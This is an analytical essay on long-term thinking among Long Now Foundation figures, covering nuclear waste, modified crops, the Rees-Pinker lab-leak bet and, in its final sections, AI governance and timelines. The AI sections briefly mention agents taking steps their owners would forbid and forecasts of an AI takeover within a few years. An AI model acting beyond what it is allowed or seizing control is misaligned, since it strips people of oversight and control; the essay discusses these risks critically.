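The calculation assumes that someone will keep looking after the drums. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the custodians disappear during the century and the waste then does 1,000 units of harm. Even if a better method is certain to arrive, the expected total for waiting is 30 + (0.95 × 40) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 118, and burial is the better choice. The risk also grows if each generation puts off the decision. With a 1 per cent chance of losing the custodians in any century, the chance of keeping them for a hundred centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

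Eno's letter doesn't address the possibility that the waste's keepers will disappear, though the Clock's designers had planned for the loss of their own culture. Drums that need guards and maintenance would fail in that case, whereas engineers bury waste deep underground so that nobody has to look after it. Eno complained that Yucca Mountain would need "constant upkeep", but this objection applies better to the drums. *Thinking About Time* (Brand 2003), a background paper from Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, reprints the Clock's principles. These principles conflict when applied to nuclear waste, since evolvability favours keeping the waste within reach and the possible loss of its keepers favours burying it.

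The United States still has no permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, and most of it remains at the power stations. The Long Now Foundation recommended keeping the waste in short-term storage and setting a date to reconsider, but nobody has set that date. By contrast, Ialenti, who wrote a thesis on the licensing process for Yucca Mountain, described that process to the Foundation as a million-year procedure.

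### Many small mistakes

Taleb (2013), in *To Stewart Brand*, answered Eno with the general principle that harm grows faster than the size of the shock that causes it. A fall from ten metres injures someone more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre, and one big stone hurts more than the same weight of pebbles thrown one after another. Taleb argued that everything fragile that has survived must respond this way. Millions of tiny earthquakes occur every year, and if each damaged a coffee cup in proportion to its size, the cup would have broken long ago.

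Suppose, for example, that harm equals the size of a shock squared. One shock of size 10 does 10² = 100 units of harm, while ten shocks of size 1 do only 10 × 1² = 10. More generally, if a shock of size *X* is split into *k* equal parts, the total harm is:

*k* × (*X*/*k*)² = *X*²/*k*

Splitting it into ten therefore cuts the harm to a tenth. Taleb's own figures imply a steeper curve, since he says that a 20 per cent cut in carbon might reduce the harm by more than half. If harm grew with the square, that cut would reduce it by only 36 per cent, because 0.8² = 0.64. For a reduction of more than half, harm would have to grow slightly faster than the cube, and Taleb gives no evidence that it does.

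His first rule is to divide sources of harm into many small ones, "provided these don't interact". Carbon dioxide doesn't meet that condition, because emissions from a thousand small power stations end up in the same atmosphere and warm the planet as much as if they had all come from one. The rule also doesn't help when harm is proportional to the size of the shock, since ten shocks of size 1 are then as bad as one of size 10.

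Brand had more or less recommended the opposite. Udell (2009) summed up the principle of Brand's book *Whole Earth Discipline* as "concentrate the harmful stuff," on the grounds that casks of nuclear waste do less damage than coal residue scattered across the landscape. Brand's approach seems right for something people can contain, as long as the container holds, but Taleb is worried about what happens when it fails.

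Taleb also puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces something new. If they ask for evidence that they are harming the planet, he thinks they should have to show that they aren't. He argues that nature has survived trillions of small trials, while the side effects of human inventions such as trans fats, tobacco and thalidomide often took a long time to appear. He considers it safer to remove a recent addition than to make another, because the effects of removing something are easier to predict. Germany's reactors are an awkward case for this view because they were also a recent addition, and Eno complained that people had removed them without thinking about what would replace them.

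Taleb judges a technology by whether he thinks its mistakes can stay local. Nuclear power "may be OK" in small quantities, though he doesn't say how small, and he warns that errors in storing waste get worse the longer the waste lasts. A genetically modified crop could spread one company's error around the world, and he compares using such crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. But he also says it is wrong to call anything good or bad without specifying a quantity, and a small, isolated field of modified maize is a small quantity. To reject even that field, he needs to show that the risk will spread whatever the grower does.

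### Ghost stories

Brand replied in his letter to Dyson that "a gene is not a germ". A transferred gene is a specific tool that works only in specific organisms, and it can't spread like a plague. Microbes have been swapping genes for 3.8 billion years and do so constantly in our guts, so Brand considered gene transfer about as bottom-up as anything in nature. Engineers had been transferring genes since the 1970s, and billions of people had consumed the results, including insulin, cheese and corn, with no proven harm.

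The record of safe use is weaker evidence than it seems against the kind of disaster Taleb fears. If there were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of twenty years in a row without one would still be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Brand's argument about mechanism is better, because it gives a reason why the catastrophe shouldn't happen at all. But natural gene transfer doesn't fully answer Taleb, because he objects to people planting the same novelty across the world in a few years, and bacteria in the gut don't do that.

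Brand thought the public debates about both technologies had turned into ghost stories. He thought the one about Fukushima rested on the belief that all radiation is harmful. He claimed that none of the many long-term studies of moderate increases in radiation had detected a measurable effect on cancer. That is no longer true, because in 2023 INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported that deaths from solid cancers rose with the radiation dose, including at low doses. Brand can't say the danger is imaginary, but he can still say that people exaggerate it, since the extra risk to each worker was small.

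He argued against the precautionary principle by quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein a list of innovations that would have failed a strict test, including antibiotics, X-rays and the vaccines for measles and smallpox. This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety for everything. It is weaker against Taleb's position, because he cares most about harms that spread, and a bad reaction to a vaccine affects only the person who had it. Sunstein's examples are also inventions that turned out well, and the same test would have stopped thalidomide and tobacco, which are Taleb's examples.

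Brand's alternative is "cautionary vigilance", in which people break the question of whether a technology is good or bad into specific arguments that evidence can settle over time. For nuclear power, these include cost, air pollution, waste storage and the spread of weapons. For modified crops, they include pesticide use, resistant weeds and the flow of genes into other plants. People then keep checking whether the worries are "proving out more than the hopes" and adjust policy to match.

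This seems a sensible way to handle herbicide-resistant weeds, which appear gradually enough for farmers to respond, but it is a poor defence against irreversible harm. Taleb's letter mentions risks that "show up too late", and for those the decisive evidence would come only with the disaster.

### Has a laboratory ever caused a new disease?

Brand's procedure can be applied to his own claim that every great plague came from nature and that "no new diseases whatever have come from human laboratories". About six years after he wrote this, Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, a city with a major institute for coronavirus research, and the claim became much harder to make with confidence.

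Most of the evidence still favours Brand. The WHO (2025) announced that its 27 expert advisers, after more than three years' work, thought the weight of evidence pointed to a virus that spread from animals. They couldn't exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that virologists who study the question are much less divided than the American intelligence agencies, some of which lean towards a leak with low to moderate confidence. The earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold live animals. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, put the odds that this was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

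So Brand's claim is probably still true, but it covers only *new* diseases. Foot-and-mouth, an old disease, escaped from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey in 2007 and caused a serious outbreak among livestock. In 2011, before Brand wrote his letter, two research groups showed how to make the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and more transmissible. They did this to stay ahead of natural mutations, and neither virus escaped.

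### The bet

Brand and Kevin Kelly had already created a stricter way to hold people to their predictions when they founded Long Bets in 2002. The Foundation runs it, and Kelly calls it an "accountability mechanism" in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. Two people publicly bet on something important at least two years ahead. jefftk (2019) explains in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that each puts up the same amount, at least $200, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

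Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the site that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the effects of an attack. Under the detailed terms, reproduced in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and the highest count from three health bodies would apply. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the $400 bet in 2017. He thought that few people wanted senseless destruction and that fewer still had the skill to engineer a superbug.

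Covid easily passed a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus came from. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men write that they conferred in the first week of January 2021, when the expert consensus would have made Pinker the winner. They agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

It didn't come. Rees and Pinker settled on a new rule in 2022, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said a laboratory origin was more likely than not. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) confirms that they agreed to use a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as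 "No", so Pinker won.

The rule settled the bet, but Pinker himself wrote that winning would not resolve the scientific question. Most of the agencies had never taken a position, as Ridley complained, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. Pinker had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so he won the bet even though he thought Rees was probably right. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, but he told Ridley he hoped nobody would ever find out, because identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China. Cautionary vigilance depends on people wanting the evidence, and even Rees, who had predicted the disaster, wasn't sure he wanted it.

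Equal stakes also discourage bets on unlikely disasters, because a bet at even odds makes sense only for someone who thinks the event more likely than not. A 10 per cent chance of a man-made plague would be an excellent reason to tighten laboratory security, but a person who bet on it at even odds would lose nine times out of ten. Long Bets is therefore better for exposing overconfident forecasters than for helping a government decide which unlikely disasters to prepare for.

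### Who decides?

Rees and Pinker could change their rule by agreement because there were only two of them. When Dyson (2014) took up Brand's letter, she set aside nuclear power and modified crops and asked "how society can work collectively to make long-term decisions in the first place". She had little hope for national governments, which she considered too big and too remote from people's daily lives. She preferred cities, where residents can see what a policy does and move away if they dislike it. Stockholm's road tolls were unpopular before they began, but Dyson had heard of a later poll in which a majority said they had been in favour all along.

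Her own experiment was the Way to Wellville, a five-year contest among five communities to improve their health on five measures. She admitted that five years "may sound pathetic" as long-term thinking, but it was further ahead than most health insurers looked, and she hoped that visible results would encourage people to look further. She also thought the approach was risky because people who measure short-term performance too precisely may forget about the long term.

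Cities seem a good place to learn about school lunches and road tolls, where the people who choose a policy mostly live with its results. They are less suited to the technologies in the earlier letters. A town can refuse to store nuclear waste, but the waste then has to stay somewhere else, and no city can vote on what its neighbours put into the atmosphere. Taleb, who calls himself a localist and fears the centralised state, made an exception for such cases. He would normally rely on penalties for those who cause harm, but he thought the state might have to ban activities whose harm might come hundreds of years later, and for which nobody could easily trace who was liable.

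## What does the long view say about AI?

The disputes over nuclear waste and modified crops were about whether people would notice a mistake in time to correct it. Eno did not see AI as that sort of problem when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. His answer, *Just A New Fractal Detail In The Big Picture* (2015), describes a morning at his cottage near Norwich. He would eat porridge, ring someone about damp-proofing and plant daffodils, without understanding how the oil had reached his boiler or how anyone runs a supermarket.

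Eno's ignorance didn't worry him, because he had "almost absolute faith" in what he called a vast supercomputer named Global Civilisation. Thousands of generations had built it out of tools, sciences, customs and rules of thumb. People feed it a problem, such as wanting porridge, and get back a solution they don't really understand. Eno concluded that we had been living happily with artificial intelligence for thousands of years, and that the kind made by computers was "just the latest step".

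He also recalled reading that human brains began to shrink about 10,000 years ago, when people became specialists who relied on one another. Anthropologists disagree about when the shrinking began, and some doubt that it happened at all.

### Is civilisation already an AI?

Eno was right that people can depend on a system none of them understands as a whole, but somebody understands each part of it. If his boiler broke, he could call an engineer who knew how boilers work. Nobody, including the people who train large AI models, can yet give a comparable account of how one reaches a particular answer.

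Civilisation also gave people time to adjust. Farming took thousands of years to spread from the Middle East across Europe, whereas doctors, teachers and advertisers were using systems like ChatGPT within two years of its release in November 2022. Global Civilisation also has no aim of its own, but an AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal it has been given, and it may choose steps its owner would have forbidden.

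The analogy is weakest on errors. Suppose a town has ten shops, each with a one in ten chance of failing to open on a given day. If the failures are independent, all ten will be shut together on about one day in ten billion. If the shops all depend on a single ordering system that fails equally often, they will all be shut on about one day in ten. Much of civilisation resembles the first case, because people who make a mistake in one place can copy someone who got it right elsewhere, but a company that runs millions of copies of one model is closer to the second.

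It is also odd that Eno trusted civilisation so completely, given his earlier warning against assuming that things would keep getting better.

### Can the next most probable word surprise anyone?

By the end of 2024 Eno was less impressed by AI and more worried about it. He contributed to *The AI We Deserve* (2024), a *Boston Review* forum on an essay by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Eno had tried several programs that write songs or make pictures. They reminded him of Samuel Johnson's remark about a dog walking on its hind legs, which impresses people only because the dog can do it at all. He asked why a system designed to take "the next most probable step" should produce anything surprising.

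A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(passage) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

Programs usually pick words at random, in proportion to these probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. If the most likely word had a 90 per cent chance at every step, the chance of a 100-word passage containing only such words would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so less likely choices are normal. Eno's own essay includes a counterexample in the good results he recalled from Markov chain generators, which also choose each step by probability and take far less account of what came before.

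The most probable words needn't be commonplace either. After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by rewarding right answers, which changes which words are probable. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians would have solved these problems long ago if the obvious next step had been enough.

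So Eno's explanation was wrong, but his boredom may still have been justified. Training can reward correct proofs because a computer can check them, but no computer can check whether a song is worth hearing. In October 2025 Eno told the podcast host Ezra Klein, in *A Breath of Fresh Air With Brian Eno*, that everything he made with ChatGPT came out the colour of "munge", his childhood word for the brownish water left after a day of painting. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that judgement of taste.

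### Owners and brakes

In *Boston Review*, Eno worried mainly about who owned AI and what they wanted from it. He complained that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed concern about possible harms as "safety-ism", and wished that more "safety-ists" had been around when companies wrote the algorithms for social media. Those companies had set out to maximise engagement, which he considered code for maximising profits, and the result was an "abyss of spleen-venting hostility". He expected AI companies to repeat the mistake by rushing products to market before anyone understood their effects on society.

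He has kept to this view since. In 2025 he told Zane Lowe of Apple Music that his biggest problem with AI was that "the same few people" owned it, as Will Simpson reports in *In terms of what it's done to societies, it's been a catastrophe*. He told Klein that AI was like a car that can do 750 miles an hour and has no brakes, because brakes would slow down the profits. New things normally meet some friction as they enter the world, he said, which gives people time to see what is happening and correct it.

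Eno was more definite about social media than the evidence allows when he told Klein that the collapse of democracy in most of our countries was "very traceable" to it. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were. However, three months can't undo years of use, and the experiment couldn't show what would have happened if nobody had ever had an engagement-driven feed.

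His remedy was for half the profits from generative AI to go back to society, since the models learn from what everyone has written. Klein pointed out that the companies were not yet making much profit. The proposal would share any gains more fairly, but it would not provide a way to slow AI down.

Changing AI's owners might not do so either. In an Associated Press interview that the radio station WGAU published as *Brian Eno on relaunching Opal Records, 'Music for Airports,' AI and Palestine* (2026), Eno called them "some of the worst people" to be in charge of it. He also said they were competing to outdo one another instead of asking what would benefit the world. Kinder owners would face the same competition. Each company gains by going faster, whatever the others do, much as each player gains by defecting in a single round of Axelrod's game. Public ownership is not an obvious solution.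 The computer scientist Terry Winograd, replying to Morozov in the same forum as Eno, doubted that government control would be an improvement, given today's governments.

Eno also said in 2026 that the public should have a say while a technology is still emerging, and that because it didn't, we now have AI agents "far too powerful for any of us to understand". OndaRock's *Brian Eno prepara 12 album di inediti e bacchetta Ed Sheeran* (2026), an Italian report of the interview, adds that he blamed a serious failure of regulation. His concern contrasts with his time at the cottage, when not understanding things was a normal part of a good morning.

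Eno didn't explain how the public should take part. In the *Boston Review* forum, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, offered her country's experiments in online democracy as a model. Even with good procedures, though, people have to know what to ask for. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the effects are clear, it has become hard to change. Eno had touched on the first half of this dilemma in 2003, when he remarked on how weakly beginnings are linked to endings. If that were always true, public influence at the beginning would achieve little. His support for public participation is compatible with that remark only if early decisions can at least preserve the freedom to change course later.

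That would be a natural position for someone who wanted the Clock to be evolvable, but Eno hasn't stated it. Neither the 2015 essay nor the 2024 one invokes the long now or future generations, and he didn't bring them up when he discussed AI with Klein or the Associated Press. When Klein asked him about Brand, he called his friend "a very long-term thinker" and went on to talk about photographs of the Earth. The connection between the long now and AI is therefore an inference, and the Clock's design is probably the best basis for it. One of the design principles was transparency, and Eno wants much the same of AI.

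### Pace layers

In his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand pictured a civilisation as six "pace layers" that change at different rates. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People try things out in the fast layers, and the slow layers keep what works and restrain what doesn't.

Brand adapted the scheme from the architect Frank Duffy, who had noticed that a building's furniture moves every few days, its wiring lasts a decade or two and its structure may stand for a century. Eno seems to have helped Brand with an early sketch of the diagram, but the theory is Brand's. When Eno explained his music to Klein, he borrowed a related idea from Brand's book *How Buildings Learn*, that people start buildings but never finish them.

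On this argument, AI moves at the speed of commerce because companies competing for customers release new models every few months. Legislatures take years to agree on a law, and customs about what is acceptable may take a generation to form. By the time these slow layers respond, the AI they are responding to no longer exists. Alan Rusbridger, who writes from outside the Foundation, makes a similar complaint in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, and thinks that even the people building AI can't keep up with it.

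Governments can be slow to regulate new technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them before passing the Act in 2024. Italy's data protection authority could act faster because it already had a privacy law to enforce. It blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return a few weeks later once OpenAI had made changes.

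Brand thinks a healthy civilisation needs a gap in speed between the layers, but the gap becomes dangerous when something in a fast layer can do permanent damage before a slow one reacts. Pace layers can't show whether AI is dangerous in this way, because the scheme contains no measurements. It also doesn't settle which layer should adjust, so people who accept it could ask companies to slow down or governments to speed up. The Long Now Foundation has considered the second view too, and found "much to appreciate" in a 2025 talk by Klein and Derek Thompson, who want American government to "rediscover speed as a progressive value".

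### Older intelligences and a bet

Hillis agrees with Eno that computers are not the first artificial intelligences, but he finds this less comforting. In his 2019 essay *The First Machine Intelligences*, he argued that companies and nation states already behave like superhuman intelligences. They are made of people and information systems, can do things no individual can, and develop goals that differ from those of their members. He sketched some futures in which states or companies control the new machines, and others in which the machines pursue their own goals or those of humanity as a whole.

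This is a better analogy than Global Civilisation, because a company has aims and can act on them. It also suggests possible remedies, such as company law, elections and courts. These have a mixed record, and they work partly because companies need employees, who can refuse orders or talk to the press. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents would remove that check.

Kevin Kelly, who sat with Eno on the Foundation's first board, doubted that superhuman AI made sense as an idea. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines could surpass us. He also thought that people who expect a superintelligence to solve everything forget that discoveries require experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. His second point has lasted better. Mathematics needs laboratories less than any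 other science, so the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of how quickly AI could cure a disease. As for his first point, a machine would be dangerous even if it beat people only at planning, persuasion and writing software.

In the first wager on Long Bets, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000. In the original test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. In Kapor and Kurzweil's much harder version, three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must do as well as most of the human contestants when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

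If each judge independently has a probability *q* of taking the machine for a person, the chance that it convinces at least two of the three is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who talked to GPT-4.5 for five minutes took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. With *q* at 0.73, the formula gives about 82 per cent. A judge with two hours would be harder to fool, and the machine still has to pass the ranking, but Kapor's side of the bet looks much weaker than it did in 2002. But a win for Kurzweil would show only that a machine can pass for a person, and other abilities, such as mathematics, can be tested without a two-hour conversation.

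Speakers at the Foundation's talks in 2025 disagreed about both what AI is and what it will do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that brains also work by prediction, and that AI continues a history in which living things have joined to form larger and cleverer wholes. If he is right, describing AI's output as the "next most probable step" does not diminish it. Kate Crawford focuses on what AI systems are made of and who controls them. Her *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces the industry to the mines, power stations and badly paid workers it depends on, and with Vladan Joler she has charted the relation between technology and power since 1500. She takes the long view by studying the past, and her work supports Eno's worry about AI's owners more directly than anything in the Clock does.

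Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology, took the long view furthest. According to The Long Now Foundation, he told its audience that we won't be able to control the consequences of creating artificial intelligence on a planetary scale. He saw no cause for grief in this, because if the evolution of intelligence doesn't end with one species of primate, that is "the happiest news possible". Eno wants people to care about their descendants, and had always assumed they would be human. Bratton's talk shows that a person can think about the very long term without worrying much about whether humans will still exist.

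### Three years or ten thousand?

Some forecasters now expect the decisive period for AI to be very short compared with the 10,000 years the Clock is meant to run. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback, as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

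If Christiano is right, thinking about the year 12,000 looks like a distraction. The urgent work is to test models, secure laboratories and pass laws, and a mountain clock helps with none of it. People don't need to care about distant descendants to have a reason to do this work. A 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is reason enough even for someone who thinks only a week ahead.

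The opposite answer is that a long horizon is the best reason to wait. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system for a year costs people one year's worth of its benefits, and that a disaster would destroy those benefits for the next *T* years. If the delay lowers the probability of disaster by *r*, it is worthwhile when:

*r* × *T* > 1, which means *r* > 1/*T*

Someone who looks 50 years ahead should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by more than 2 percentage points, while someone who looks 10,000 years ahead should accept it for a cut of 0.01 percentage points.

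This makes the disagreement smaller than it seems. If a year's delay would cut the risk by 5 points, both people should wait, and the Clock adds nothing to the argument. The long horizon changes the decision only when the cut is between 0.01 and 2 points. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, and a rule that justifies waiting for a hundredth of a point will probably justify it again every year. The delay would also harm people who are ill now if AI could have cured them. The calculation also assumes that everybody waits, and if only the more careful companies stop, the risk may go up. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) acknowledges that slowing down would be hard practically and politically, but still calls it the right decision.

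In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect there to be more time. They think AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. In Brand's terms, the slow layers would still set the pace, and patiently improving them would be the best preparation for AI.

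This seems right for hospitals, schools and courts, where an AI system cannot change anything until someone decides to use it. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because a system that seized control would not need an institution to adopt it. A long horizon is therefore less useful if AI can do its greatest harm without anyone's permission.
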